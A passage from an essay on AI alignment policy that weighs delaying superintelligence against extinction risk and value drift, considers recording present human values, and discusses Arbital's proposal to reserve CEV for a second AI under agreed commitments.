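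The other course is to delay the AI. Dearnaley compared building superintelligence in 10 years, with a 10 percent risk of human extinction, and in 110 years, with a 5 percent risk. If the value of the future grows as the cube of time while humanity spreads through the galaxy, starting a century later reduces the total after a million years by only about 0.03 percent. Improving the odds of survival from 90 to 95 percent raises its expected value by about 5.6 percent. His calculation covers only extinction. Waiting would lose its advantage if the extra century also brought a risk of more than about 5.3 percent that human values would change so badly that the future was worth nothing to us.

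Either delay would be compatible with recording present values first. Archives, surveys, genomes and brain scans cannot reproduce a person, and they would overrepresent people who write online. But a later population could compare itself with these records without having to obey them. Making the records binding would have the same faults as an early cutoff, so they are more useful as evidence of how values have drifted than as votes on what to extrapolate.

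The Arbital entry reserves CEV for a second advanced AI. It suggests that people agree on CEV and set up commitments and checks now, so that whoever controls that AI keeps to the agreement. The same agreement could cover how to treat modified people and manufactured minds. People would find it easier to accept a fair rule now, before they know whether their own grandchildren will be modified, but those grandchildren would have to keep an agreement they did not make.
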